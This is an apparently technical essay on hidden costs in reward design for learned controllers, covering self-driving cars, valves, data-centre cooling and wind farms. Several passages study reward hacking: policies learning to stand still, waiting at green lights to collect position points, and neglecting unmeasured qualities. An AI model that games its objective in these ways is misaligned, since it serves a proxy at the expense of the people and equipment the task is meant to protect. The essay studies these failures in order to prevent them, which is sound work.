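Taking the bend 20 per cent faster therefore roughly doubles the rubbing, since $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$. Real tyres are more complicated, but it is clear enough that faster cornering increases the rubbing. The policy makes progress sooner by cornering faster, and the reward has no term for tyre wear.

### Passengers and other road users

A reward for progress takes no account of how passengers feel. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like can frighten the passenger even when the stop is safe. A limit on deceleration might not catch this, because the fright comes before the brakes go on. So "comfort" probably needs several entries on the list.

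The designer can list everyone outside the car who has to react to it: drivers behind and alongside, cyclists, pedestrians at crossings, and residents of the street. Knox and colleagues add the public body that maintains the road. In the traffic experiments of Pan and colleagues, the people harmed were the drivers stuck on the ramp.

*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "exogenous feedback" for effects that spread beyond the environment the designer specified. In one example, a car's sensors cover only the road surface, so the job of avoiding an accident shifts to pedestrians. In another, automated cars that all minimise their own travel time crowd out the remaining human drivers. Both examples are hypothetical, and Lambert and colleagues concede that such effects are by definition hard to predict.

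More recently, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a team preparing for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, trained policies in simulation by self-play, meaning the surrounding cars ran the same kind of policy. The policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. That burdens the other vehicles, which have to brake or give way. Self-play probably makes this burden harder to detect, because a car that always makes room for its copies keeps the collision count low.

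Emissions from the traffic behind are easy to miss because they occur outside the automated car. Suppose the automated car cuts in and makes a petrol car of the same weight slow from 8 to 4 metres per second. The petrol car loses three quarters of its 48 kJ of kinetic energy and can't recover any of that loss. If its engine turns a quarter of the fuel's energy into motion, getting back up to speed burns about 4 millilitres of petrol. That is a trivial amount for one car, but several cars may have to brake each time, and a taxi might cut in hundreds of times a day.

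### What the previous driver was saving

An existing controller often conserves things that its specification doesn't mention. A learned controller that replaces it can meet the same specification without conserving them. So the designer should record the existing controller at work, with as many sensors as possible, and look for quantities that stay low or steady.

In simulations, Sabaa and Emam compared a learned policy with a conventional controller that uses a model of the car to work out the best commands for the next five seconds, and repeats the calculation at every step. The conventional controller's objective covered tracking, speed and the size of its commands, but not energy. It still recovered 59.9 per cent of the energy it used for driving, because it had advance information about the end of the route and could plan its braking. The basic learned policy had information only about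 the present stretch of road and recovered 9.3 per cent. Adding information about the road up to 30 metres ahead raised that to 23.1 per cent with the same reward. Some hidden costs therefore come partly from information the controller lacks.

In most cars, the controller to be replaced is a person. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned driving policy in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. nuPlan scores comfort using limits on quantities such as acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Replayed human drives scored 99 out of 100 for comfort, and the learned policy scored 89, although its reward penalised breaking the same limits. The test favours the humans because the limits come from human driving, but the drivers mostly met them, presumably without being given a figure for jerk.

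Some human driving habits, such as speeding, don't belong on the list. In the same tests, almost all of the automated planners kept to the speed limit better than the human drivers did.

For the car with the progress-and-collision reward, the list now looks something like this:

| What the car can use up | Driving that uses more of it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge or fuel | Needless stops, high speed, late braking | Owner |
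| Brake pads | Hard stops on the friction brakes | Owner, and anyone breathing the dust |
| Tyres | Fast cornering, hard acceleration | Owner |
| Passenger comfort | Jerky steering, sudden or late braking | Passengers |
| Other people's time | Hesitating at junctions, blocking a lane | Drivers behind, pedestrians |
| Fuel and clean air in nearby traffic | Forcing other cars to brake | Other drivers, residents |

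### What standard hazard methods add

Engineers already use two methods for predicting what could go wrong with a machine that are also worth using to check the list. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they write down how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next, then rate how severe, likely and detectable the failure is. A carmaker will usually have such an analysis already, so the designer can easily use it to find forgotten parts.

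FMEA starts from failures, though, and a hidden cost can occur without one. An FMEA of the Boston drone would probably have listed a burnt-out motor, with excess current as a cause, which might have prompted someone to measure the current in flight. It would have helped less with the wasted charge, because no part has failed when a drone just has to land early.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses people want to prevent and the control loops that could lead to them. For each command, the analyst considers four possibilities: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too early or too late. For braking, the second includes a car that stops for no reason and delays the traffic behind it, even though every part works. This makes STPA better suited than FMEA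 to learned controllers, whose hardware is often working perfectly.

STPA's results depend on which losses the team lists at the start. A team that lists only injuries will flag a needless stop because the car could be hit from behind, but will overlook the brake wear and the wasted petrol. STPA also examines commands in particular situations, so it can miss wear that builds up over thousands of commands that are each acceptable. It is therefore better to list what the controller can use up first, then use those entries as the losses.

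### What published driving rewards leave out

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in depth, writing to their authors for missing details. The ten are from 2017 to 2020, so the results are dated, but the checks are still useful. They name eight kinds of outcome that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel consumption, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside.

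Their appendix prints all ten rewards, most of which combine some form of speed or progress with a collision penalty. None has a term for fuel, electricity or wear, and none penalizes the car for delaying other people. Only one has a term its makers described as smoothness, which is a fixed penalty for every step in which the car accelerates or brakes.

Knox and colleagues propose eight "sanity checks" for a reward, including one for missing outcomes. A missing outcome is a warning, as are an outcome counted twice, a reward adjusted by trial and error until the policy behaves, and an incomplete description of the task. The other four checks are for terms that prescribe how to drive, loopholes, an unreasonable tolerance of risk, and scores that rank two drives in the wrong order. A reward that fails any of these four is definitely flawed.

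The ranking check needs no training. Knox and colleagues calculated the scores for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and for leaving the car parked. Anyone would choose the parked car. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven scored the drive with the crash higher.

The risk check adds a successful drive. In their worked example, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and arriving safely 10. If $p$ is the chance of arriving safely, driving and staying parked score equally when

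$$-5 = 10p - 10(1-p), \qquad p = 0.25$$

So driving outscores staying parked as long as the car has fewer than three crashes for each safe arrival. On one-kilometre routes, that threshold is one crash every 0.83 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine real rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still outscore staying parked. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

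A designer can easily adapt the ranking check to find hidden costs by describing two drives that arrive at the same moment without a collision, one with gentle braking and the other with a hard stop at every light. If both drives get the same score, brake wear is a hidden cost.

A later review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found similar gaps. It cites nine papers that leave out comfort entirely, two of which were also among Knox and colleagues' ten. Papers that did include comfort measured different things, such as acceleration, jerk or steering angle, and none covered the fullest definition that the reviewers knew of. The review also found that the rewards consistently left out fuel efficiency and other economic costs.

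A penalty meant for one cost may also partly limit another. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists five papers with a term for braking and classifies that term under comfort. A penalty for hard braking would also reduce wear on the brake pads, although nobody chose its size with pad wear in mind.

### Recent systems that count energy

More rewards have since included energy, mostly in research on vehicle economy. The car-following reward in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes distance travelled per unit of fuel. The truck reward mentioned earlier covers electricity, the driver's time and the owner's share of a collision claim, all in money. It has no term for tyres or brakes, and the reward for Jaeger and colleagues' policy omits both of these as well as energy.

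Sabaa and Emam measured what an energy term can change. They trained four policies for the same number of steps but with different schedules of exercises. Only the full schedule included an energy term, and only in its last stage.

| Training schedule | Energy term | Tracking error (m) | Net energy used (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory bends only | No | 0.332 | 58.10 |
| Introductory bends, then full-path practice | No | 0.312 | 47.51 |
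| Full-path practice only | No | 0.323 | 63.65 |
| Full schedule | Last stage | 0.379 | 26.89 |

The three policies trained without the energy term have tracking errors within 2 centimetres of one another, but the highest energy use among them is a third above the lowest. The full schedule cut energy use by at least 43 per cent and added 5 to 7 centimetres of tracking error.

In a separate comparison, the energy term didn't reduce accuracy. The baseline used a crude substitute, a penalty on the size of the acceleration command. This penalised slowing down as much as speeding up, so it discouraged the braking that recovers energy. It also duplicated a penalty already in the reward, which tripled that penalty's weight. When a proper energy calculation replaced the substitute, the share of energy recovered rose from 9.3 to 32.7 per cent and the tracking error fell from 0.459 to 0.398 metres.

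These percentages come from simulations on an S-shaped track only 52 metres long, where most of the recoverable energy comes from the stop at the end. They would be very different on a motorway. Sabaa and Emam also suggest that their policy's smooth commands preserve the actuators, but they did not measure wear. The evidence is still weakest for tyres and brakes.

### How many terms are too many

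Knox and colleagues criticize rewards for what they omit, and so do Abouelazm and colleagues. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, warn instead that too many terms make a reward harder to tune, send the learner conflicting signals and obscure the main task. They acknowledge that energy use matters in driving, but advise designers to decide what counts as completing the task and then add only the terms they need.

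The survey doesn't test this claim, but Jaeger and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for it. They compared their own reward, based on the share of the route completed, with an established one called Roach, which adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. With a small batch of experience per training update, Roach led to a better driving score, 34 against 21. With batches four times larger, which make it practical to train on far more data, Roach's score fell to 2 and the new reward's rose to 38. Many of the cars trained with Roach learned not to drive, since a stationary car in the right position still collects points for position and heading. In other runs, cars waited at green lights because standing correctly at the next red light earned more.

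But Jaeger and colleagues' reward isn't really short. Five conditions, including speeding and discomfort, reduce the credit for progress, and six others, including collisions, end the episode. The difference is mainly in how the terms combine. A car that makes no progress earns nothing, however comfortable the ride is.

The same researchers also found a case for giving comfort more influence. For nuPlan, they tried a version that added separate points for comfort, speed compliance and keeping clear of other cars. The comfort score rose from 89 to 97 and the overall score from 91.3 to 93.9, although they had also doubled the training. In early trials in CARLA, another simulator, this kind of reward made driving worse. The policy could collect the points there by standing still, whereas in nuPlan it can't avoid driving because cars start at the speed of the recorded human driver.

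A longer reward made little difference in another test. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained one set of policies on a reward for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and another on a longer reward with comfort and lane-keeping terms. Both sets had low collision rates among cars that drove as they did, but did poorly among cars that followed a standard model of human driving.

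The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Knox and colleagues also object to terms that reward particular ways of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or overtaking, which they found in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. Roach's position and heading terms are examples, and Li and colleagues approvingly quote Knox and colleagues' advice to specify outcomes and leave the method to the learner. Energy use and tyre wear are outcomes, and none of the experiments that count against long rewards tested a term for either. The one set of experiments with a proper energy term supports including it.

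Even so, Li and colleagues' warning is a good reason not to turn every entry on the list into a term in the objective. An entry can stay out as long as somebody records the decision. Lambert and colleagues propose a document for this, the Reward Report, which covers what the system optimises, whom it may affect and how its makers plan to maintain it. It also has a change log, so if the drivers behind complain, the designer can see whether anyone considered their time and why the objective left it out.

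## Deciding which costs to measure

A designer could probably find some way to measure every entry on the car's list, but sensors cost money to buy, fit and calibrate, and somebody has to look at the readings. Neth gives a test for when measuring is worth its price. Let $u$ be the utility a person cares about, $s^*$ the state that optimising the proxy leads to, and $s_0$ the state before optimisation starts. Neth defines

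$$\text{ideal proxy loss} = \max_s u(s) - u(s^*), \qquad \text{actual proxy loss} = u(s_0) - u(s^*)$$

where the maximum covers every feasible state. Ideal proxy loss compares the proxy's result with the best possible one. If measuring and optimising everything that matters costs less than this loss, the measuring pays for itself. Actual proxy loss compares the proxy's result with leaving things alone, and is positive whenever Neth's Actual Balance condition holds.

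In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, the best feasible state has a utility of 6.64, while maximising happiness alone gives 4.25. The ideal loss is the difference, about 2.4, wherever the world starts. Maximising happiness raises utility slightly from the poorer start, so the actual loss there is negative, but measuring beauty would still be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by less than 2.4. Likewise, a learned controller can outperform the one it replaces and still have a hidden cost worth measuring.

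Neth's test compares measuring everything with measuring only what the proxy covers. Designers usually buy one sensor at a time, and they don't know the loss in advance. They can estimate a sensor's value by multiplying the chance that the controller raises the cost it measures, the size of the increase, and the share of the increase the sensor would help prevent.

### A worked example with a valve

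Take a valve in a cooling plant, with made-up numbers. The valve costs \$20,000 and lasts ten years, or \$2,000 a year. The designer thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a new learned controller will halve the valve's life by moving it too often, which would add another \$2,000 a year. A wear sensor would let the staff catch and cure the problem 80 per cent of the time. Its yearly value is

$$0.25 \times 0.80 \times \left(\frac{20{,}000}{5} - \frac{20{,}000}{10}\right) = 400$$

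The sensor is worth having if it costs \$300 a year, including the time spent reading it, but not if it costs \$500. The next table shows how much each guess would have to change, with the others unchanged, for the sensor to break even at those prices.

| Guess | Figure used | Break-even at \$300 a year | Break-even at \$500 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the controller shortens the valve's life | 25% | 19% | 31% |
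| Share of cases caught and cured | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Valve's life if the controller shortens it | 5 years | 5.7 years | 4.4 years |

The sensor's value depends most on the valve's shortened life. A 10 per cent error in that figure changes the sensor's value by about 20 per cent, while the same error in the chance or the share changes it by 10 per cent. The sensor is worth \$171 a year if the valve would last seven years under the new controller, and \$933 a year if it would last three.

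This guess is also the easiest to improve without buying anything. If the manufacturer rates the valve for a certain number of movements, the designer can simulate the old and new controllers and count the valve's movements under each.

The calculation leaves out the cost of stopping the plant. If every worn-out valve caused \$30,000 of lost production, halving a valve's life would cost another \$3,000 a year, and the sensor would be worth \$1,000. A designer who can't justify \$500 every year might still borrow a sensor for the first year, because a fix found that year keeps saving money afterwards.

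### What different measures catch

A total, such as the electricity recorded by a building's meter, includes all the electricity a controller wastes, even in ways nobody thought of. It would reveal the cooling plant that heats and cools the same air at once. But it doesn't show where the waste is, and ordinary variation can hide a small problem. If a building draws 500 kilowatts, give or take 20 with the weather, nobody will notice a pump wasting 2 kilowatts.

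A local reading, such as the temperature of one joint in a robot's leg, can show a small problem and its location, but it covers only that joint. A controller trained to keep the knee cool may shift the load to the hip, which has no sensor. Local sensors therefore make most sense on parts whose loss would be serious.

Usage counts, such as the number of times a valve reverses direction, often take no extra work to collect because the commands are already logged. They also work in a simulator that models neither heat nor wear. But they count every event the same, so a tiny correction adds as much as a full stroke. Adding up the distance the valve travels fixes part of this.

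Where no sensor fits, the designer can estimate the cost from a model, for instance by calculating a bearing's wear from its load and speed. The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's assumptions. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that estimated how much water data centres consume. In a US example, earlier analysts' study design choices could change the answer about 24-fold. Designers can still use a model this uncertain to rank two controllers if its errors affect both equally, but a learned controller may run the machine in ways the model's makers never tested.

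For most machines, a sensible start is to meter whatever enters the plant and count the commands already in the log. Both are cheap, and the results can help the designer decide where to put local sensors.

### Measures to keep out of the objective

Some measures of cost are better left out of the objective. For example, the number of valve reversals may track wear quite well as long as nothing is optimising it. If the objective penalises reversals, the controller may learn to hold the valve barely open for hours, which reduces the count but lets fast-moving water erode the valve's seat. Leaving the count out of training keeps it as independent evidence of wear.

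"Chill optimization", a strategy Neth discusses, also needs independent evidence. The designer optimises a proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stops and looks for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, not the true utility itself. Neth acknowledges that even this can be difficult to know, because harm may appear late or have a cause other than the optimisation. Monitoring several costs gives the designer a better chance of noticing harm, but it can't reveal a loss that none of them reflects.

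Monitoring gives weaker protection if the staff keep retraining the controller until the monitored figures look good, because they are then optimising those figures too, only more slowly. Monitoring is also a poor choice for a cost that can do serious damage before anyone reads the chart.

### When measured work crowds out unmeasured work

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and reward it. In one of their examples, a factory worker paid by the piece may neglect or abuse shared machines. In another, a teacher paid by test scores may stop teaching curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills the tests cover.

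In the two-task version of their model, a worker puts effort $t_1$ into a task the employer can measure and $t_2$ into one the employer can't. The employer's benefit is $B(t_1, t_2)$, and the worker's personal cost of the effort is $C(t_1, t_2)$. The worker receives a fixed amount plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured work. If the worker doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

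$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where the subscripts mark derivatives. $B_1$ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work. $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops to do it, and $B_2$ is the value of each unit dropped. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth \$10 and displaces half a unit of other work worth \$16 per unit. The best bonus is then \$2. If the other work is worth \$20 per unit, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer can measure the first task perfectly and wants more of it. Where the tasks make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should exceed \$10.

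Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result about a home-improvement contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done without care is worthless. The contractor finds attention to either task equally tiring, and will happily do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The best contract in this case pays a fixed sum, because any bonus for punctuality, however small, would draw all the contractor's attention away from care. With fixed pay, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

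They also applied the model to machine wear. A worker uses a machine to produce output and can also spend time maintaining it, but nobody can measure the change in the machine's value. If both activities matter enough, an employer who owns the machine should pay a fixed wage. If the worker owns the machine, a strong reward for output becomes reasonable, because the worker also bears the loss from neglecting it.

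### How far this applies to a controller

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the argument to reward design. A designer can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is harder to reward the car for accommodating other drivers. They suggest that the designer may have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly so that a less reliable reward for cooperation still has some effect. They argue that in some cases the reward should leave out an easily measured outcome altogether.

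This advice needs adjusting because a controller has no effort of its own to ration. Halving a worker's bonus matters because the bonus has to overcome the worker's reluctance to do more. If a controller's objective has only one term, halving that term doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. A fixed wage has no useful equivalent either, because a network can't learn from a reward that stays the same whatever it does, whereas the contractor on fixed pay still does some good work unprompted.

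A controller's incentive for accuracy can be weakened by giving accuracy a smaller weight relative to other terms, or by setting a cap beyond which more accuracy brings no more reward. In the one-number plant, a cap just above the lowest possible error would allow a gain of 0.9, which saves effort, but also a gain of 1.1, which wastes it. The cap removes the reason to use extra effort to improve accuracy, but gives the controller no reason to avoid wasting effort.

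Competition for a limited resource does carry over to controllers. Motor current used for tracking can't also extend flight time, whether or not the controller has any aversion to effort. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI agents by replacing effort with a fixed budget of resources. They assume that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its score and partly on what its designer wants, and prove that the agent never gives unmeasured qualities more than their ideal share of the budget and usually gives them less.

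An agent can spend far more on what is measured than its designer would want. Suppose two qualities matter equally, only one is measured, and each grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. The ideal split is even. If the score and the designer's real wishes influence the agent equally, it spends 80 per cent on the measured quality. If the score has 90 per cent of the influence, it spends 99 per cent. A controller trained from scratch has no source of goals except its objective, so it presumably spends almost everything on the measured quality. This model covers only exchange, not waste, because every unit of resource spent improves one of the qualities.

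Wang and Huang add that an unmeasured quality suffers less if work on a measured quality also improves it. On a drone, for example, current, heat and motor wear tend to rise together, so a single current sensor gives some protection against all three. A cost that tends to rise when the measured costs fall needs its own sensor.

### Electricity and water in data centres

Water use is a cost of this kind in data-centre cooling. The industry usually measures efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that each kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.2 for cooling, fans, pumps and losses in the power supply. PUE does not count water. Many data centres shed heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. This usually takes less electricity than running a chiller with dry cooling, so an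 operator can lower PUE by using more water. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre operators, warns that the industry's benchmarking data rarely shows this trade-off.

Operators who do measure their water consumption use a second ratio, water usage effectiveness (WUE), in litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled both ratios for liquid-cooled data centres, using weather from 57 cities in 19 climate zones. With evaporative cooling, PUE ranged only from 1.074 to 1.182, while WUE ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour. Much of the water use depended on one control setting, the outdoor temperature at which the system starts spraying. The last column below converts the paper's median WUE values into yearly water use for a data centre whose computers draw a steady 10 megawatts.

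| Spraying starts at | Median water use (L/kWh) | Yearly use at 10 MW (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.214 | 106 |
| 10 °C | 0.820 | 72 |
| 20 °C | 0.369 | 32 |
| 30 °C | 0.026 | 2 |
| 40 °C | 0.000 | 0 |

If a learned controller could set this temperature and were trained only to lower PUE, its training would not favor the bottom of the table over the top.

However, dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 75.6 per cent of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature that Zhang and colleagues modelled. They assumed that an evaporative system runs its spray pumps constantly, while a dry cooler on a mild day can run its fans slowly and use very little power. The percentage doesn't describe existing data centres, because the model gives equal weight to every climate and to coolant temperatures up to 50 °C. Still, the result means that PUE hides a water cost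 at some sites but not at others.

PUE can also hide extra electricity use. Warmer coolant needs less chilling, but it makes the computer chips hotter, so they leak more current and draw more power. That extra power counts as computing, so it goes into the bottom of the ratio. Suppose the computers use 100 units of electricity and everything else uses 10, for a PUE of 1.10. If warmer coolant changes these to 104 and 8, PUE improves to 1.08, but an ordinary meter on the whole site would show total use rising from 110 to 112. For evaporative systems, Zhang and colleagues found that total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco, although the cooling part of PUE continued to improve at higher temperatures.

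Whether a water meter is worth its price depends partly on whether the designer counts the town's losses as well as the operator's. The operator's water bill may be small, but the town has to share the supply. Zhang and colleagues cite Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which consumed 355 million gallons in 2021, 29 per cent of the city's total. The price of a meter is trivial compared with that. Public figures are still incomplete. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a white paper, found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no water usage effectiveness (WUE) figure. Amazon Web Services funded the paper, which ranks Amazon's data centres as the most water-efficient.

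Replacing PUE with WUE would only reverse the problem. The data-centre company Equinix explains in *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) that the quickest way to lower WUE is to avoid evaporative cooling, but doing so can increase electricity use. Saving water doesn't always conflict with saving electricity. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned controller that cut fan electricity by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent in a live pilot, because moving less air left less to cool and humidify.

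A data centre that meters both its water and its electricity will still miss the water used to generate that electricity. Suppose that, for each kilowatt-hour of computing, dry cooling saves 1.2 litres of water on site but uses an extra 0.1 kilowatt-hour of electricity. Masanet reports that common kinds of generation other than hydropower consume less than 5 litres per kilowatt-hour. With those kinds, generating the extra electricity consumes less than half a litre, so dry cooling still saves water overall.

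With hydropower, whether the switch saves water depends on how the analyst counts evaporation from the reservoir. One US source that Masanet cites gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if all the evaporation is attributed to electricity. It gives 4.32 if the analyst subtracts what would have evaporated without the dam and divides the rest among the reservoir's uses. At 4.32 litres the switch still saves water, but at 84 it uses 8.4 litres to save 1.2. A designer can reasonably include metered on-site water in a cooling controller's objective. The hydropower figure is safer on a chart that people review, because a controller trained on it would be optimising an accounting convention.

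## Putting a measured cost into the objective

A designer who has measured a cost, such as the water a cooling plant evaporates, can put it into the objective in three common ways. The designer can add a fixed penalty for each unit of it, set a limit on it, or penalize rapid changes in the controller's commands, which often wear out parts and waste power.

### A price for each unit

To price a cost, the designer subtracts it from the reward with a weight $\rho$:

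$$\text{objective} = \text{task reward} - \rho \times \text{cost}$$

Putting a measured cost into the objective works best when the task and the cost share a unit, usually money, because the designer can then calculate the weight instead of finding it by trial and error. Suppose the maker of the \$20,000 cooling valve rates it for a million movements. Each movement then costs 2 cents in wear. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the controller should move the valve only when that saves at least 0.2 kilowatt-hours.

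In the one-number plant, the price of effort and the best gain are linked by $\rho = (1-K)/K^2$, as before. Solving for the gain gives

$$K = \frac{1}{P}, \qquad P^2 = P + \rho$$

where $P$ is the positive solution, and also the lowest total of error plus $\rho$ times effort that the controller can reach. A price of 0.75 gives $P = 1.5$ and $K = 2/3$. The error is then 1.125 and the effort 0.5. Compared with training on error alone, the effort has halved and the error has risen by an eighth.

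### A limit, and the multiplier that enforces it

Often the designer doesn't know how heavily to weight a quantity but does know its limit, such as a motor's rated current or the noise level allowed by a planning permit. Suppose the effort in the one-number plant must not exceed 0.5. Effort is $K/(2-K)$, so the largest gain allowed is $2/3$. A weight of 0.75 on effort produced the same controller.

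Nobody can solve for the gain of a large neural network in this way, so the usual method is to let training find the price. The price becomes a multiplier, $\lambda$, which the training program adjusts after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{effort} - 0.5)\bigr)$$

The number $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. While the controller exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and effort is penalized more heavily. While the controller is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.

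With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda$ starting at zero, the best gain is 1 and the effort is 1, which is 0.5 over the limit. The multiplier rises to 0.5, and the best controller for that multiplier has an effort of 0.58. The multiplier then rises to 0.58, then 0.63, and settles at 0.75. This final value is the rate at which the error falls as the limit is relaxed, so relaxing the limit by 0.01 would reduce the error by about 0.0075.

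The penalty and the limit no longer lead to the same controller when the plant changes. For example, the motor might weaken so that each command moves the number only half as far, or someone might fit a motor twice as strong as the original. The table shows the best controller after retraining.

| Motor | Price of 0.75: error | Price of 0.75: effort | Limit of 0.5: error | Limit of 0.5: effort | Price implied by the limit |
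|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half strength | 1.47 | 1.11 | 2.53 | 0.50 | 3.94 |
| Original | 1.125 | 0.50 | 1.125 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Double strength | 1.02 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the weak motor, the fixed penalty on effort lets effort more than double, while the limit holds effort down and lets the error grow. If effort stands for electricity, the penalty is probably the better choice, since a weak motor is a fair reason to use more. If it stands for heat in a winding that fails above a certain temperature, the designer needs the limit.

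The strong motor shows that a limit does not discourage effort below it. With this motor, the controller can reach the smallest possible error without using its whole allowance, so the implied penalty on effort is zero. It uses a third more effort than the controller with an explicit penalty to reduce the error by 2 per cent. A designer who also cares about effort below the limit can combine the limit with a small penalty.

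A limit used in training also isn't enforced afterwards. If the motor weakens and nobody retrains the controller, the old gain of $2/3$ leads to an effort of 0.8. Since the multiplier usually responds to an average over many episodes, single episodes can exceed the limit even when nothing has changed.

### Load and noise limits in wind farms

Limits are well suited to wind farms, where reducing one loss can increase another that has a natural ceiling. A turbine leaves a wake of slow, turbulent air, and turbines in that wake produce less power. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that wakes reduce the output of large offshore farms by 10 to 20 per cent. Wakes also increase fatigue load, the repeated bending that eventually cracks a part, by 5 to 15 per cent on downstream turbines.

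Each turbine normally faces straight into the wind, which maximises its own output. In wake steering, the controller turns a front turbine slightly away from the wind. That turbine loses some power, but its wake shifts sideways, and the turbines behind can gain more than the front one loses. Steering also changes the mechanical loads on the turbines, for instance when the shifted wake covers only part of a rotor and each blade passes in and out of slow air.

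Many learned controllers still train on power alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) studies one such controller in a wind tunnel and acknowledges that structural loads and component lifetime are part of the wider problem.

Bizon Monroc and colleagues built a set of simulated wind farms for training such controllers. Their example reward is the power produced minus $\alpha$ times a load penalty, with $\alpha$ set to 1 by default. They scaled the two terms to similar sizes, which helps training but doesn't make 1 the right weight. The penalty measures different things in their two simulators. The fast one doesn't model loads, so they substituted turbulence and the variation in wind speed across the rotor. The detailed one calculates the bending of the blades. A controller moved from the fast simulator to the detailed one is therefore penalized for a different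 quantity, even if $\alpha$ stays the same.

They also limited each turbine to turning for at most 10 per cent of the time. This limit needs no multiplier, because the program can check each command before carrying it out and reject any that would exceed the limit. Rejecting commands works for limits on the commands themselves, but it is much harder to apply to fatigue, which also depends on the wind over the following minutes.

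#### Limits on blade load

Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tried to limit fatigue itself. They simulated three turbines in a row, each with its own learned controller, which could turn the turbine up to 30 degrees either way. All three controllers shared one reward. Its power part was the farm's gain over a baseline in which every turbine faced the wind. Its load part was

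$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{\max} - \Delta & \text{if } \Delta > \Delta_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in bending load at the root of the blades, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is 10, 20 or 30 per cent. A detailed structural simulation would have been too slow to run at every step, so a small neural network trained on such simulations estimated the load.

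These limits allow more damage than they appear to. Fatigue damage rises steeply with load, and for glass-fibre blades engineers commonly assume that it grows with about the tenth power of the load. On that assumption, a 10 per cent increase in load uses up a blade's fatigue life 2.6 times as fast, and a 30 per cent increase nearly 14 times as fast. Many blades have some life to spare, but they would need a very large margin to absorb a 14-fold increase.

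Åstrand and colleagues then tested one set of controllers for each limit in 50 minutes of simulated turbulence that the controllers had not encountered before. They present the results as graphs, which show the ranking more clearly than the exact gains.

| Limit on the load increase | Farm power | Blade load |
|---|---|---|
| None | Highest | Rose, mainly on a downstream turbine |
| 30% | Lower | Rose less than with no limit |
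| 20% | Lowest of the four | Rose less than with no limit |
| 10% | Above the 20% controllers | Hovered around the limit and broke it |

All four produced more power than the baseline. With no limit, the load on the front turbine fell, because turning a turbine can reduce or increase the strain on its blades, depending on the direction.

The controllers with the 10 per cent limit were the exception. They broke the limit and produced more power than those with the 20 per cent limit, as one would expect if the limit only partly constrained them. There were already signs of this during training, when the penalty fell to zero by about 30,000 steps under the looser limits but stayed active much longer under the 10 per cent limit.

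A multiplier might have helped here. The penalty grows by a fixed amount for each point of load above the limit, so a controller can still score better by breaking the limit if that produces enough extra power. A multiplier would have kept raising the penalty until breaking the limit no longer improved the score, at least in the turbulence used for training. Åstrand and colleagues suspect that these controllers were operating close to the limit, where unfamiliar turbulence easily pushed them over. If so, a designer could also train with a stricter limit than the real one. But each limit was tested only once, so the odd result could be partly luck.

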